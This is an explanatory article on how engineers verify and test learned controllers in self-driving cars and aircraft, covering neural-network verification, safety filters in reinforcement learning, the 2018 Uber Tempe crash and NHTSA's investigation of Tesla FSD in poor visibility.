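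A good overall record also cannot rule out poor performance in degraded conditions. Suppose Waymo's vehicles drove 1% of their miles, or 2.7 million, with some part of the backup not working. If they had serious crashes at five times the human rate during those miles, the expected number would be about three, which is the number in the whole record. The total alone therefore could not rule out such a rate.

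A developer could better estimate how much safety a backup adds by recording which backups were working on every mile and checking whether each intervention was necessary. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car had to brake. Analysts would have to use the data recorded just before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Waymo's researchers and others have built similar simulations, but the results depend on how the simulation makes other road users behave. A count of necessary interventions would also omit hazardous errors that the backup missed but that, by luck, caused no collision.

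## What can be verified about the learned controller alone?

Without a backup, the harm rate equals λ, the rate of the learned controller's hazardous failures. Records from vehicles with a working backup rarely show these failures, but engineers can learn more about λ by analysing the controller mathematically or by running it without its backup somewhere a crash does no damage.

### Bounding a network's outputs

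A neural network is a long formula. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

Testing evaluates the network on one input at a time, whereas verification takes a whole set of inputs, such as every distance between 10 and 14 metres, and computes a range that is certain to contain every output for that set. If that range includes no unsafe command, the network can't issue one for any input in the set.

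The computed range is usually wider than the true one. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural-network verification is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Practical tools instead compute a wider range quickly. If it is too wide to settle the question, they split the input set into smaller pieces and try again.

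A loose range never produces a false proof, but it can leave a true requirement unproven. A verifier can therefore return three results: "verified", "falsified" (it has found an input that breaks the requirement) and "unknown".

### A toy example

To show that a vehicle stays safe over time, the verifier has to combine the network with a model of the vehicle. It bounds the network's commands, computes the set of states those commands could lead to, and uses that set as the network's next input.

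Suppose a toy car is approaching a wall. Once a second, a network with two neurons receives the distance x in metres and sets the speed u, in metres per second, for the next second:

u = 0.5 × ReLU(x − 4) − 0.5 × ReLU(x − 12).

The car travels at 4 m/s when it is more than 12 m away, slows down as it gets closer, and would stop at 4 m. After each second the new distance is x − u.

The car starts between 10 and 14 m from the wall. The first neuron outputs between 6 and 10, and the second between 0 and 2. The speed is half the first output minus half the second. From these ranges alone, it could be as low as 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 m/s or as high as 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0 = 5 m/s. After one second, the distance is therefore between 10 − 5 = 5 m and 14 − 2 = 12 m.

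The second step starts from that range. The first neuron outputs between 1 and 8 and the second outputs 0, so the speed is between 0.5 and 4 m/s, and the distance afterwards is between 1 and 11.5 m. This proves that the car can't hit the wall in the first two seconds.

| Time | Distance the verifier computes | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 to 14 m | 10 to 14 m |
| 1 s | 5 to 12 m | 7 to 10 m |
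| 2 s | 1 to 11.5 m | 5.5 to 7 m |
| 3 s | −2.75 to 11.5 m | 4.75 to 5.5 m |

At the third step the verifier can no longer rule out a collision, although the real car is never closer than 4.75 m. The calculation treats distance and speed as unrelated, so it allows for a car that is 10 m away and travelling at 5 m/s, even though this network never commands that speed at that distance. Each step starts from the previous step's overestimated range and adds to the error.

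The proof succeeds if the verifier handles starting distances of 10 to 12 m and 12 to 14 m separately. The smallest distance it then computes after three seconds is 0.75 m. Modern tools also track how the speed depends on the distance, which tightens the ranges much more.

### What verifiers have proved

The classic case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small neural networks to replace a very large table of advisories. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier they used to prove properties of these networks. One was that, within stated input ranges, a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing.

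Properties like this concern one decision at a time. An aircraft could still lose separation through a series of decisions that each look reasonable. The neural-network category of the annual ARCH competition, whose first results appeared in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, tests tools on the harder problem of a network and a vehicle model running together. Sasaki and colleagues report the 2026 results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. Five of the results show the range:

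| Task | Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car follows a braking car for 5 s | 5 of 20 neurons | All four tools verified it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor climbs to a set height and stays there | 3 of 64 | Two tools verified it, in 33 s and 58 minutes; one got "unknown" |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 of 64 | Two tools verified it, in 135 s and 412 s; one could not |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, training for robustness | 2 of 64 | All four tools verified it, in 2 to 33 s |
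| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | 2 of 256 | Two tools tried and got "unknown" |

The robot results suggest that developers can make a controller easier to verify. During robust training, the engineers updated the network on whole sets of states instead of single points, and one tool then verified it in 2.3 seconds instead of 412.

The car-following benchmark is the closest to road driving, but its proof covers only a narrow case. The learned controller receives the exact gap and relative speed. The leading car starts at about 32 m/s and brakes at a commanded 2 m/s², far more gently than in an emergency stop. The proof doesn't cover harder braking, such as 8 m/s². It also covers only five seconds, at the end of which the leading car is still travelling at about 23 m/s.

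VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend, did worse. It uses nine networks of 100 neurons each. In the benchmark, a descending aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and must stay more than 100 feet from it vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot follows each advisory at an intermediate rate, the tools verified the two slower descents and found violations for the two faster ones. If the pilot complies in the least helpful way allowed, only the slowest descent passes. The two aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally, so these violations aren't near-collisions yet, but testing a single advisory would not have revealed them.

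The result also depends on how engineers model the connection between the network and the machine. In the single-pendulum benchmark, three tools verified the network using a model in which it updates its command 20 times a second. The fourth used a model with continuous updates and found that the same network fails. A proof therefore covers a particular network at a particular update rate.

### Why these proofs do not reach camera-driven cars

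The competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs each. Sasaki and colleagues found that the tools solved almost the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, though one tool became much faster. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers. Splitting the range of each of five inputs in half gives 32 pieces to check, but doing the same for every number in the image gives 2 to the power of 6.2 million. Tools that check one decision at a time can handle larger networks, but they don't include the vehicle in the check.

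Verification is also difficult because nobody can precisely define the set of all images with a pedestrian in them, as they can the set of all gaps between 10 and 14 metres. More computing power would not solve this. Engineers can specify every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1% in each pixel, and prove that the network's output barely changes across that set. But the set contains only slightly altered copies of one pedestrian in one street, so it doesn't include the same pedestrian with an umbrella.

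Aircraft taxiing is a useful intermediate case because the view of a runway changes little as the aircraft moves. In 2021 Sydney Katz and colleagues verified a small network that steered a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They first trained a second network to generate a plausible runway image from the aircraft's position and heading, and a few numbers that vary the image's appearance. They then joined the two networks into one with few enough inputs for existing tools to handle, and proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it excludes real images with shadows or skid marks that the generator cannot produce.

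Another approach is to leave the camera out of the proof and assume that perception is accurate to within a stated error. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues verified the neural controller of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, together with a model of the vehicle's motion. They left out the perception network because it was too complex. The proof covers the controller, but it depends on an assumption about perception, the component most likely to be wrong.

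### Learned safety certificates

Chaining steps proves safety only for as many seconds as the verifier can handle, but a certificate can prove it for all time. In the toy example, let h(x) = x − 4. If the car is between 4 and 12 m from the wall, one step halves h. If the car is further away, it travels 4 m in one step and h is still at least 4. So if h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative, and the car never comes closer than 4 m to the wall. The set of states with h ≥ 0 is an invariant set, and h works like the control barrier functions used in safety filters, except that here it certifies a fixed controller.

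For a real vehicle the right h is seldom obvious, so researchers train a second network to represent it. The certificate has to satisfy three conditions:

- h is zero or positive in every state where the vehicle may start.
- h is negative in every unsafe state.
- From any state where h is zero or positive, the controller's next command leads to another such state.

Training makes these conditions true at the sampled states. A proof requires a verifier to check them at every state in the region, using the same bounding methods as before. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, the engineers add that state to the training data, retrain and check again. Once the check succeeds, the proof holds regardless of how they found h.

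The check has the usual limits on scale, so a learned certificate is often used based on its training and testing. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), for example, uses a learned safety critic, a network that scores how safe an action is, to approximate the perfect filter in its theory. The filter searches for an action that the critic "certifies" as safe, which here means that one network scores another network's command as safe.

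### Searching for failures in simulation

When engineers cannot prove that a controller is safe, they can look for counterexamples. One method is fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt a value, such as a measured distance or a braking command, and observe whether the simulated vehicle crashes. Most random faults do not cause a crash, because the software soon replaces the bad value or the road happens to be clear.

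In 2019, Saurabh Jha and colleagues presented a more selective method, Bayesian fault injection, in a tool called DriveFI. They fitted a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables influence one another, to simulated drives. It linked quantities such as the perceived distance, the planned acceleration and the vehicle's later motion over successive moments. For a recorded scene, the model can estimate what would have happened if one value had been wrong. The safety margin is the room available to the vehicle minus the distance it needs to stop, and a fault is critical if it reduces a positive margin to zero or below. The simulator then only has to run the faults that the model predicts will be critical.

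In tests on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu, DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random fault injection found none. This result is much better evidence of how well the search works than of how safe the software is. The model selected these 561 faults, and engineers can't convert them into a failure rate without knowing how often each occurs on the road.

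A newer tool from NASA applies a similar idea to operating conditions. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, examines two networks that estimate a taxiing aircraft's position from a camera on its wing. Each simulated run down the runway takes about three minutes, so testing every combination of conditions would take too long. Their software instead fits a statistical model to the runs so far and chooses the next run near the estimated border between safe and unsafe behaviour, where another result is most informative.

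One network had a small bias on one side of the centre line, and the other made substantial errors far out on the opposite side. Both still steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the simple controller that turned their estimates into steering tolerated the errors. The analysis also showed that a training set of normal runs down the runway contained no case of an aircraft entering halfway along.

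If the simulated vehicle includes its emergency brake, a search for faults finds only those that neither the controller nor the brake handles. To learn about the controller alone, engineers have to disable the brake in the simulator and search again. Demonstrations tend to keep the backup active. Collins Aerospace and its partners, for example, simulated a defect in the learned component of a Boeing taxiing system to show a run-time monitor intervening.

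### Controllers that come to depend on a filter

Switching the backup off can reveal more than the errors it had been catching. The backup may also have changed what the controller learned.

Many controllers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Trial and error with a real vehicle can cause crashes, so engineers often put a safety filter between the learner and the vehicle during training. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) list faster learning and no safety violations during training among the benefits. They also warn that the learner may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it.

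A controller trained with a safety filter can be very unsafe without it. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained a controller for three simulated disc-shaped robots that had to cross an arena with four obstacles. A filter corrected unsafe commands throughout training. When the researchers removed the filter, robots collided in 98.3% of episodes. Every robot still reached its goal, so the controller would have scored perfectly on a test that only counted arrivals.

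They trace the failure to two causes. The first is what *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing, in which a filter turns many different unsafe commands into the same safe one. If a learner outputs 30, 40 or 50 m/s and the filter reduces each to 20, all three receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't steer the learner toward lower speeds. The learner may even overestimate the value of the fast commands, since they never lead to a bad outcome.

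The second cause is that the training data contain almost no near-collisions, because the filter keeps the robots away from them. Without the filter, a small error takes a robot into those states, much as a network that imitates human drivers can drift into positions that no human driver recorded.

To remove the first cause, the researchers trained the controller only on the corrected commands that the robots had carried out. Collisions without the filter fell from 98.3% to 8%. To address the second cause, they generated artificial near-collision states, computed what the filter would do in each, and trained the controller to imitate it. With this step added, the controller had no collisions in 300 episodes. It did worse in scenes more crowded than those used for training. With 16 robots, it collided in 7% of episodes, compared with 100% when trained without the artificial states.

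### Can the controller absorb the filter's guarantee?

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound on how unsafe the controller can be after this training. Let ρ be the safety margin in metres, and let α be the filter's setting for how quickly a robot may use up its remaining distance. Let ν be the speed by which the unfiltered controller exceeds the filter's limit at a given moment. For robots whose velocity the controller sets directly, no collision can occur as long as

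ν < αρ

at every step. With α at 2 per second and ρ at 0.1 m, the controller may exceed the limit by up to 0.2 m/s for as long as it likes. Small errors don't add up, because the limit tightens as the robot gets closer to an obstacle.

Nobody can check ν in every state, so a second result uses its average. If the robot in use visits no kind of state more than C times as often as the training sampled it, the probability of having collided with a given obstacle at any one step is at most

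C × (average of ν²) / (αρ)².

Suppose that C is 1 and ν is typically 0.02 m/s, a tenth of what the margin allows. The bound is then 1% per step. The bounds for each step add up over a trip, so at 20 steps a second the total passes 100% after five seconds and no longer guarantees anything. The robots did far better than this in the experiments, but that is evidence from testing, not from the proof.

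The simple version of the proof also doesn't cover vehicles that have to brake, such as cars, where the controller sets acceleration instead of velocity. For these vehicles, an additional error term can use up most of the margin, and the researchers rely on measurements instead of the proof.

An earlier method, *CBF-RL* (2025), is meant to build the filter's limits into the controller by rewarding commands that respect them. A humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter. Gadipudi and colleagues found that CBF-RL did about as well as their own method with one simulated robot, but that with three robots controlled through acceleration, it collided in 23% to 67% of episodes. They built the CBF-RL version themselves for this comparison, so another implementation might perform better.

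### How common is dependence?

The broadest experiment is older. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers with and without run-time assurance and tested the finished controllers both ways. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft, the same docking task that defeated the verifiers in the ARCH competition. Some controllers lost a little reward each time the protection intervened. The averages below are for one learning algorithm and one type of protection:

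| Task and training | Success with protection on | Success with protection off |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, no penalty | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, penalty for interventions | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions, penalty | 89% | 92% |

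Some controllers became dependent on their backup and others did not, even when they differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. This is awkward for a developer who updates the software every month, because a version that drives well without its backup is weak evidence that the next one will.

Penalties reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Controllers trained behind a Simplex-style switch with a precomputed safe set also ended up less dependent on protection than those trained behind a filter that makes small corrections. The researchers think this is because a switch waits until the last moment to intervene, which lets the learner experience more. A filter therefore has a drawback in training, even though it gives a gentler ride on the road.

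The controllers that performed most consistently without protection had trained without it and been penalized for each actual violation. But training without protection does not always work well. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that trained unprotected in a grid world with lava earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), disabling the protection and its penalty made control substantially worse on two of the three systems tested, a cart balancing a pole and a quadrotor. By one measure, the quadrotor's deviation from its target state tripled. Training without protection also leads to crashes, which are acceptable only in a simulator.

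Several research groups do not regard a controller's dependence on its safety filter as a defect. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller can ignore safety during training, leave it entirely to the filter, and still eventually perform as well as one trained with safety constraints. *FAITH* (2026) also includes no safety term in the task reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in operation, so that the controller learns to work with it.

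This division of labour is sensible as long as the filter always works, and it lets engineers concentrate verification on one component. But it supports no safety claim about the controller alone. If a developer trains a car this way, the safety case should treat loss of the filter as loss of safe control, even if the car has never crashed.

### Testing with the backup off

Testers can measure how much a finished controller depends on its backup by running it twice from each starting point, once with the backup and once without. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) uses this method on robot arms. In one set of 200 pairs, the backup filter raised the share of safe runs from 70.5% to 94%. It made 50 unsafe runs safe and 3 safe runs unsafe, which readers couldn't tell from the two percentages alone.

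These arms were safe in 70.5% of runs without a filter, compared with 1.7% for the robots in Gadipudi et al. Good filters could have given both similar safety records.

For one benchmark, *Detecting Is Not Choosing* left the filter's forecasting on during the unprotected runs but did not apply its decisions. A backup that only records keeps the computing load the same and logs when it would have intervened, so testers can see whether a crash followed or the controller recovered by itself. On a public road, this is safe only if something else, such as an alert test driver, can still stop the car.

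Developers who can't disconnect the backup can at least log every command it rejects. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 hours without a crash and the log shows 400 corrections. The controller alone is then less safe than the crash record suggests, but the number of crashes it would have had without the backup could be lower or higher than 400. Some corrections were probably unnecessary, while others may have prevented a series of further errors by returning the car to familiar conditions that the controller might not have reached on its own.

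### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Even a sound proof about the controller covers only a vehicle and surroundings that match its assumptions. Ruchkin and colleagues propose checking those assumptions during operation. For their underwater vehicle they list six:

1. The vehicle is in one of the states for which verification succeeded.
2. It moves as the model predicts, within a stated error.
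3. The obstacle detector measures distance to within a stated error.
4. The perception network measures the range and heading to the pipeline to within a stated error.
5. The detector misses no obstacles.
6. The detector reports no obstacles that aren't there.

Only some of these assumptions matter at any one time, and leaving out the irrelevant ones prevents needless alarms. When the detector reports no obstacle, its distance error and false alarms are irrelevant, so assumptions 1, 2, 4 and 5 matter. When it reports one, assumptions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 matter. (The formula printed in the paper swaps 5 and 6, which contradicts the paper's explanation.)

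Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds, and a final step combines the estimates. Murky water can make several assumptions fail at once, so the cautious method is again to add up their probabilities of failure. If each of four assumptions holds with a probability of 99%, all four hold with a probability of at least 96%. This is a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle is safe, because the proof no longer applies when an assumption fails, but the vehicle doesn't necessarily collide.

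The proposal is a position paper with no experimental results, and its hardest step is estimating those probabilities. The third assumption compares the measured distance with the true distance, which the vehicle cannot observe. In the car with the crooked radar, the monitor would need a second, independent measurement to find the error. If it checked only the clarity of the radar's signal, it would keep reporting high confidence in a proof that no longer applied.

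## What if the person in the driver's seat does not take over in time?

No proof about a learned controller covers every situation it will encounter on the road, so many vehicles still depend on a person behind the wheel. That person has to notice the problem, understand it and act while there is still room to stop. In 2018, the operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, was looking down towards her phone, and the car alerted her a fifth of a second before it hit and killed a pedestrian. Tesla's supervised driving system is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. US regulators suspect that it sometimes warns too late or not at all, but their investigation is unfinished.

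### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened from the car's logs and video. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

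| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the system classified her | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle, standing still | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | None |
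| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle, standing still | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

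The car slowed slightly towards the end because of a planned right turn at the next junction. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time and the system logged no faults, but the software predicted her movement poorly. Whenever her classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving sideways across the road. It then assigned her a default path, assuming that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. None of these defaults put her in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact.

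The design also made no allowance for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training included practice with them. It was therefore foreseeable that the backup would have to handle this situation fairly often.

### The second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the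 impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Pressure to reduce false interventions is common, and Uber's worry was understandable. Other vehicles had rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though the NTSB does not attribute those crashes to needless braking.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that removing the one-second pause alone would have changed little. The car was about 22 m from the point of impact when it detected the emergency. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But the system limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach that deceleration and would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber has since raised the limit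 to 20 m/s³ and removed the pause. By the same calculation, both changes together would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph.

### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both were active when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's system took control, so the car had less protection under experimental software than under an ordinary driver.

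Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 versions of the pedestrian's path, varying her walking speed and crossing angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and engaged the brakes 1.4 seconds before it. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17, braking delayed the car enough for her to walk clear, though the car did not necessarily stop.

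These results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. Volvo was assessing its own product, and it assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The system's pedestrian protection was also specified for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than this limit 1.4 seconds before impact. Still, the braking would have made a difference to the 39 mph collision unless it had performed far worse than simulated.

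Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for the deactivation. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent one at once. False alarms were Uber's reason for the one-second pause, not for the deactivation.

Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority in which circumstances. Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on while Uber's software drove. The incompatibility was a good reason not to run the two systems together unmodified, but it does not explain why, before the crash, Uber went on testing at up to 45 mph without an adequate substitute.

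The NTSB similarly found that switching off Volvo's systems without replacing their full capabilities "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and increased the risk of testing on public roads.

There is less evidence that Uber's repairs would work at the original speed. Uber ran the new tests on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, where a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but at that speed the software can wait longer before it brakes. Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, which classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Its engineers had changed the software after studying this crash, so the simulation shows that they fixed this failure but provides little evidence about others.

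### An operator who was not watching

Volvo's braking was off and Uber's own braking was restricted, so the operator was the only protection left. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. Her phone records show she was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

The NTSB found that, for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. One of these glances lasted 26.5 seconds, during an earlier lap on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The last glance began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it.

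These figures give a crude estimate of her value as a backup. If failures arose at random moments and left her no time to look up on her own, she would miss about one in three. That is very poor for a backup that has to catch rare failures of software under development.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. At 44.6 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 58 m to stop, so the operator had to recognise the danger roughly three seconds before impact. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet (194 m), more than three times that stopping distance. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so the test overstates what an ordinary driver would have noticed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its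 severity.

The agency named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The investigation also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system because it usually works. Sumwalt (2019), who chaired the agency, told the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that drivers in general are poor at monitoring automation and do badly at tasks that require passive vigilance.

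Uber filmed the operator on every trip with a camera inside the car, but managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the rest. This operator's inattention was a latent fault in the backup that checking her recordings would have exposed, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed them before the crash.

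Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars in the autumn of 2017. That operator had monitored the car's path on a laptop and recorded unusual events. Uber gave this work to the driver after installing a simpler tablet, which let the company put more cars on the road with the same staff. A colleague in the next seat would have made it harder for the driver to watch television, even though the second operator's job did not include taking the wheel. After the crash, Uber restored the position and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

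### How long a takeover takes

Even a willing person needs time to return to driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis and found that people took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. People took longer when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and were faster when the situation was urgent. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual warning alone.

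The slowest takeovers matter most for safety, and an average doesn't show them. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.5 seconds for people who had been watching the road and 6 seconds for people who had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some of that delay was a sensible choice not to hurry, so these times would overstate how long people take to respond to an imminent crash.

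Most such experiments measure when someone first steers, brakes or switches off the automation, but a person who responds quickly may still drive badly. In a simulator study by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given five seconds' warning of an obstacle acted sooner than those given seven, but generally took over less well. Simulator participants also expect something to happen, whereas Uber's operator had completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode, and most of those trips had presumably given her little reason to expect an emergency.

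About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash itself, taking control three seconds after the alert would have been far too slow, and it would have been too slow even after Volvo's simulated warning. If she had reacted to that warning in 1.5 seconds and braked at 7 m/s², she would still have hit the pedestrian at about 23 mph.

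| Interval | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Alert before impact in Tempe | 0.2 |
| Period in which Uber's software held back the brakes, without an alert | 1 |
| Volvo's simulated warning before impact | 2.5 |
| Average takeover across 129 studies | about 2.7 |
| The Uber operator's takeover earlier on the trip | 3 |
| Shortest wait before an ordinary fallback stop under UN Regulation 157 | 10 |
| Slowest takeover without an emergency in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | about 26 |

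UN Regulation 157 is an international rule for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane while the person in the driver's seat does something else. When such a system needs that person to take over, it issues a request called a transition demand and keeps driving. If nobody responds, the system must stop the car itself, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before beginning that manoeuvre. If the system or the vehicle has a severe fault, it can begin the stop at once.

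Neither American case falls under this regulation, but it is a useful comparison. Ten seconds is nearly four times the average takeover time, and the rule still provides for people who need longer or never respond. Meanwhile, the car must keep driving and handle any imminent collision itself. At 130 km/h it would travel 361 m in ten seconds, so the arrangement depends on the system still being able to drive safely.

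Even so, a ten-second handover could not have helped in Tempe, where the radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact.

### When the cameras cannot see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced degradation detection, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

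Before the driver begins to respond, the software has to detect that visibility is poor, determine that it is poor enough to matter, and issue an alert. A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a vehicle that has stopped in a cloud of dust needs 112 m to stop if its driver takes the average 2.7 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². The alert must therefore come at least 4.5 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle, or nearly eight seconds before if the driver takes six seconds to respond.

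In thick dust, the stopped vehicle may not be visible from 112 m, so a useful alert has to respond to the dust itself, before the vehicle can be seen. This is possible in principle, because a washed-out image is easier to recognise than a grey car hidden in it. But the degradation detector and the driving software both appear to depend on the same cameras, so they may fail together and give the driver no warning when FSD misses the vehicle ahead.

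This combination has occurred on the road, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In additional crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency has not published how many seconds before the crashes these alerts came, so we can't compare them directly with the 0.2 seconds in Tempe.

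NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, requires the company to supply the missing measurements of how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and any disengagement. The letter also asks for test data on drivers' reaction times and for counts of the visibility detector's correct detections, misses and false alarms. Its questions about training data suggest that the detector is itself a learned component.

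In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why, and whether it studied the effect on drivers. Research on takeovers gives some reason for concern, because people respond faster to a sound than to a visual warning alone. But drivers may learn to ignore a chime that sounds too often. Nobody has shown that the change contributed to any of the crashes.

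### What investigators have established about FSD

NHTSA counts nine crashes in which FSD may have failed to cope with poor visibility or to warn the driver in time. One person died and another was injured. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

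Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) explains that the agency must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. The analysis is not a finding that the cars are defective, and the agency still calls the problem an "alleged defect" in its letter. In this respect the evidence is much weaker than in Tempe, where investigators published a complete timeline, examined video of the operator and reached conclusions.

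The number of crashes does not give a failure rate either. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. There is also no published figure for how far these cars drove in glare, fog or dust. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but that would not show how many of the miles were driven in bad weather.

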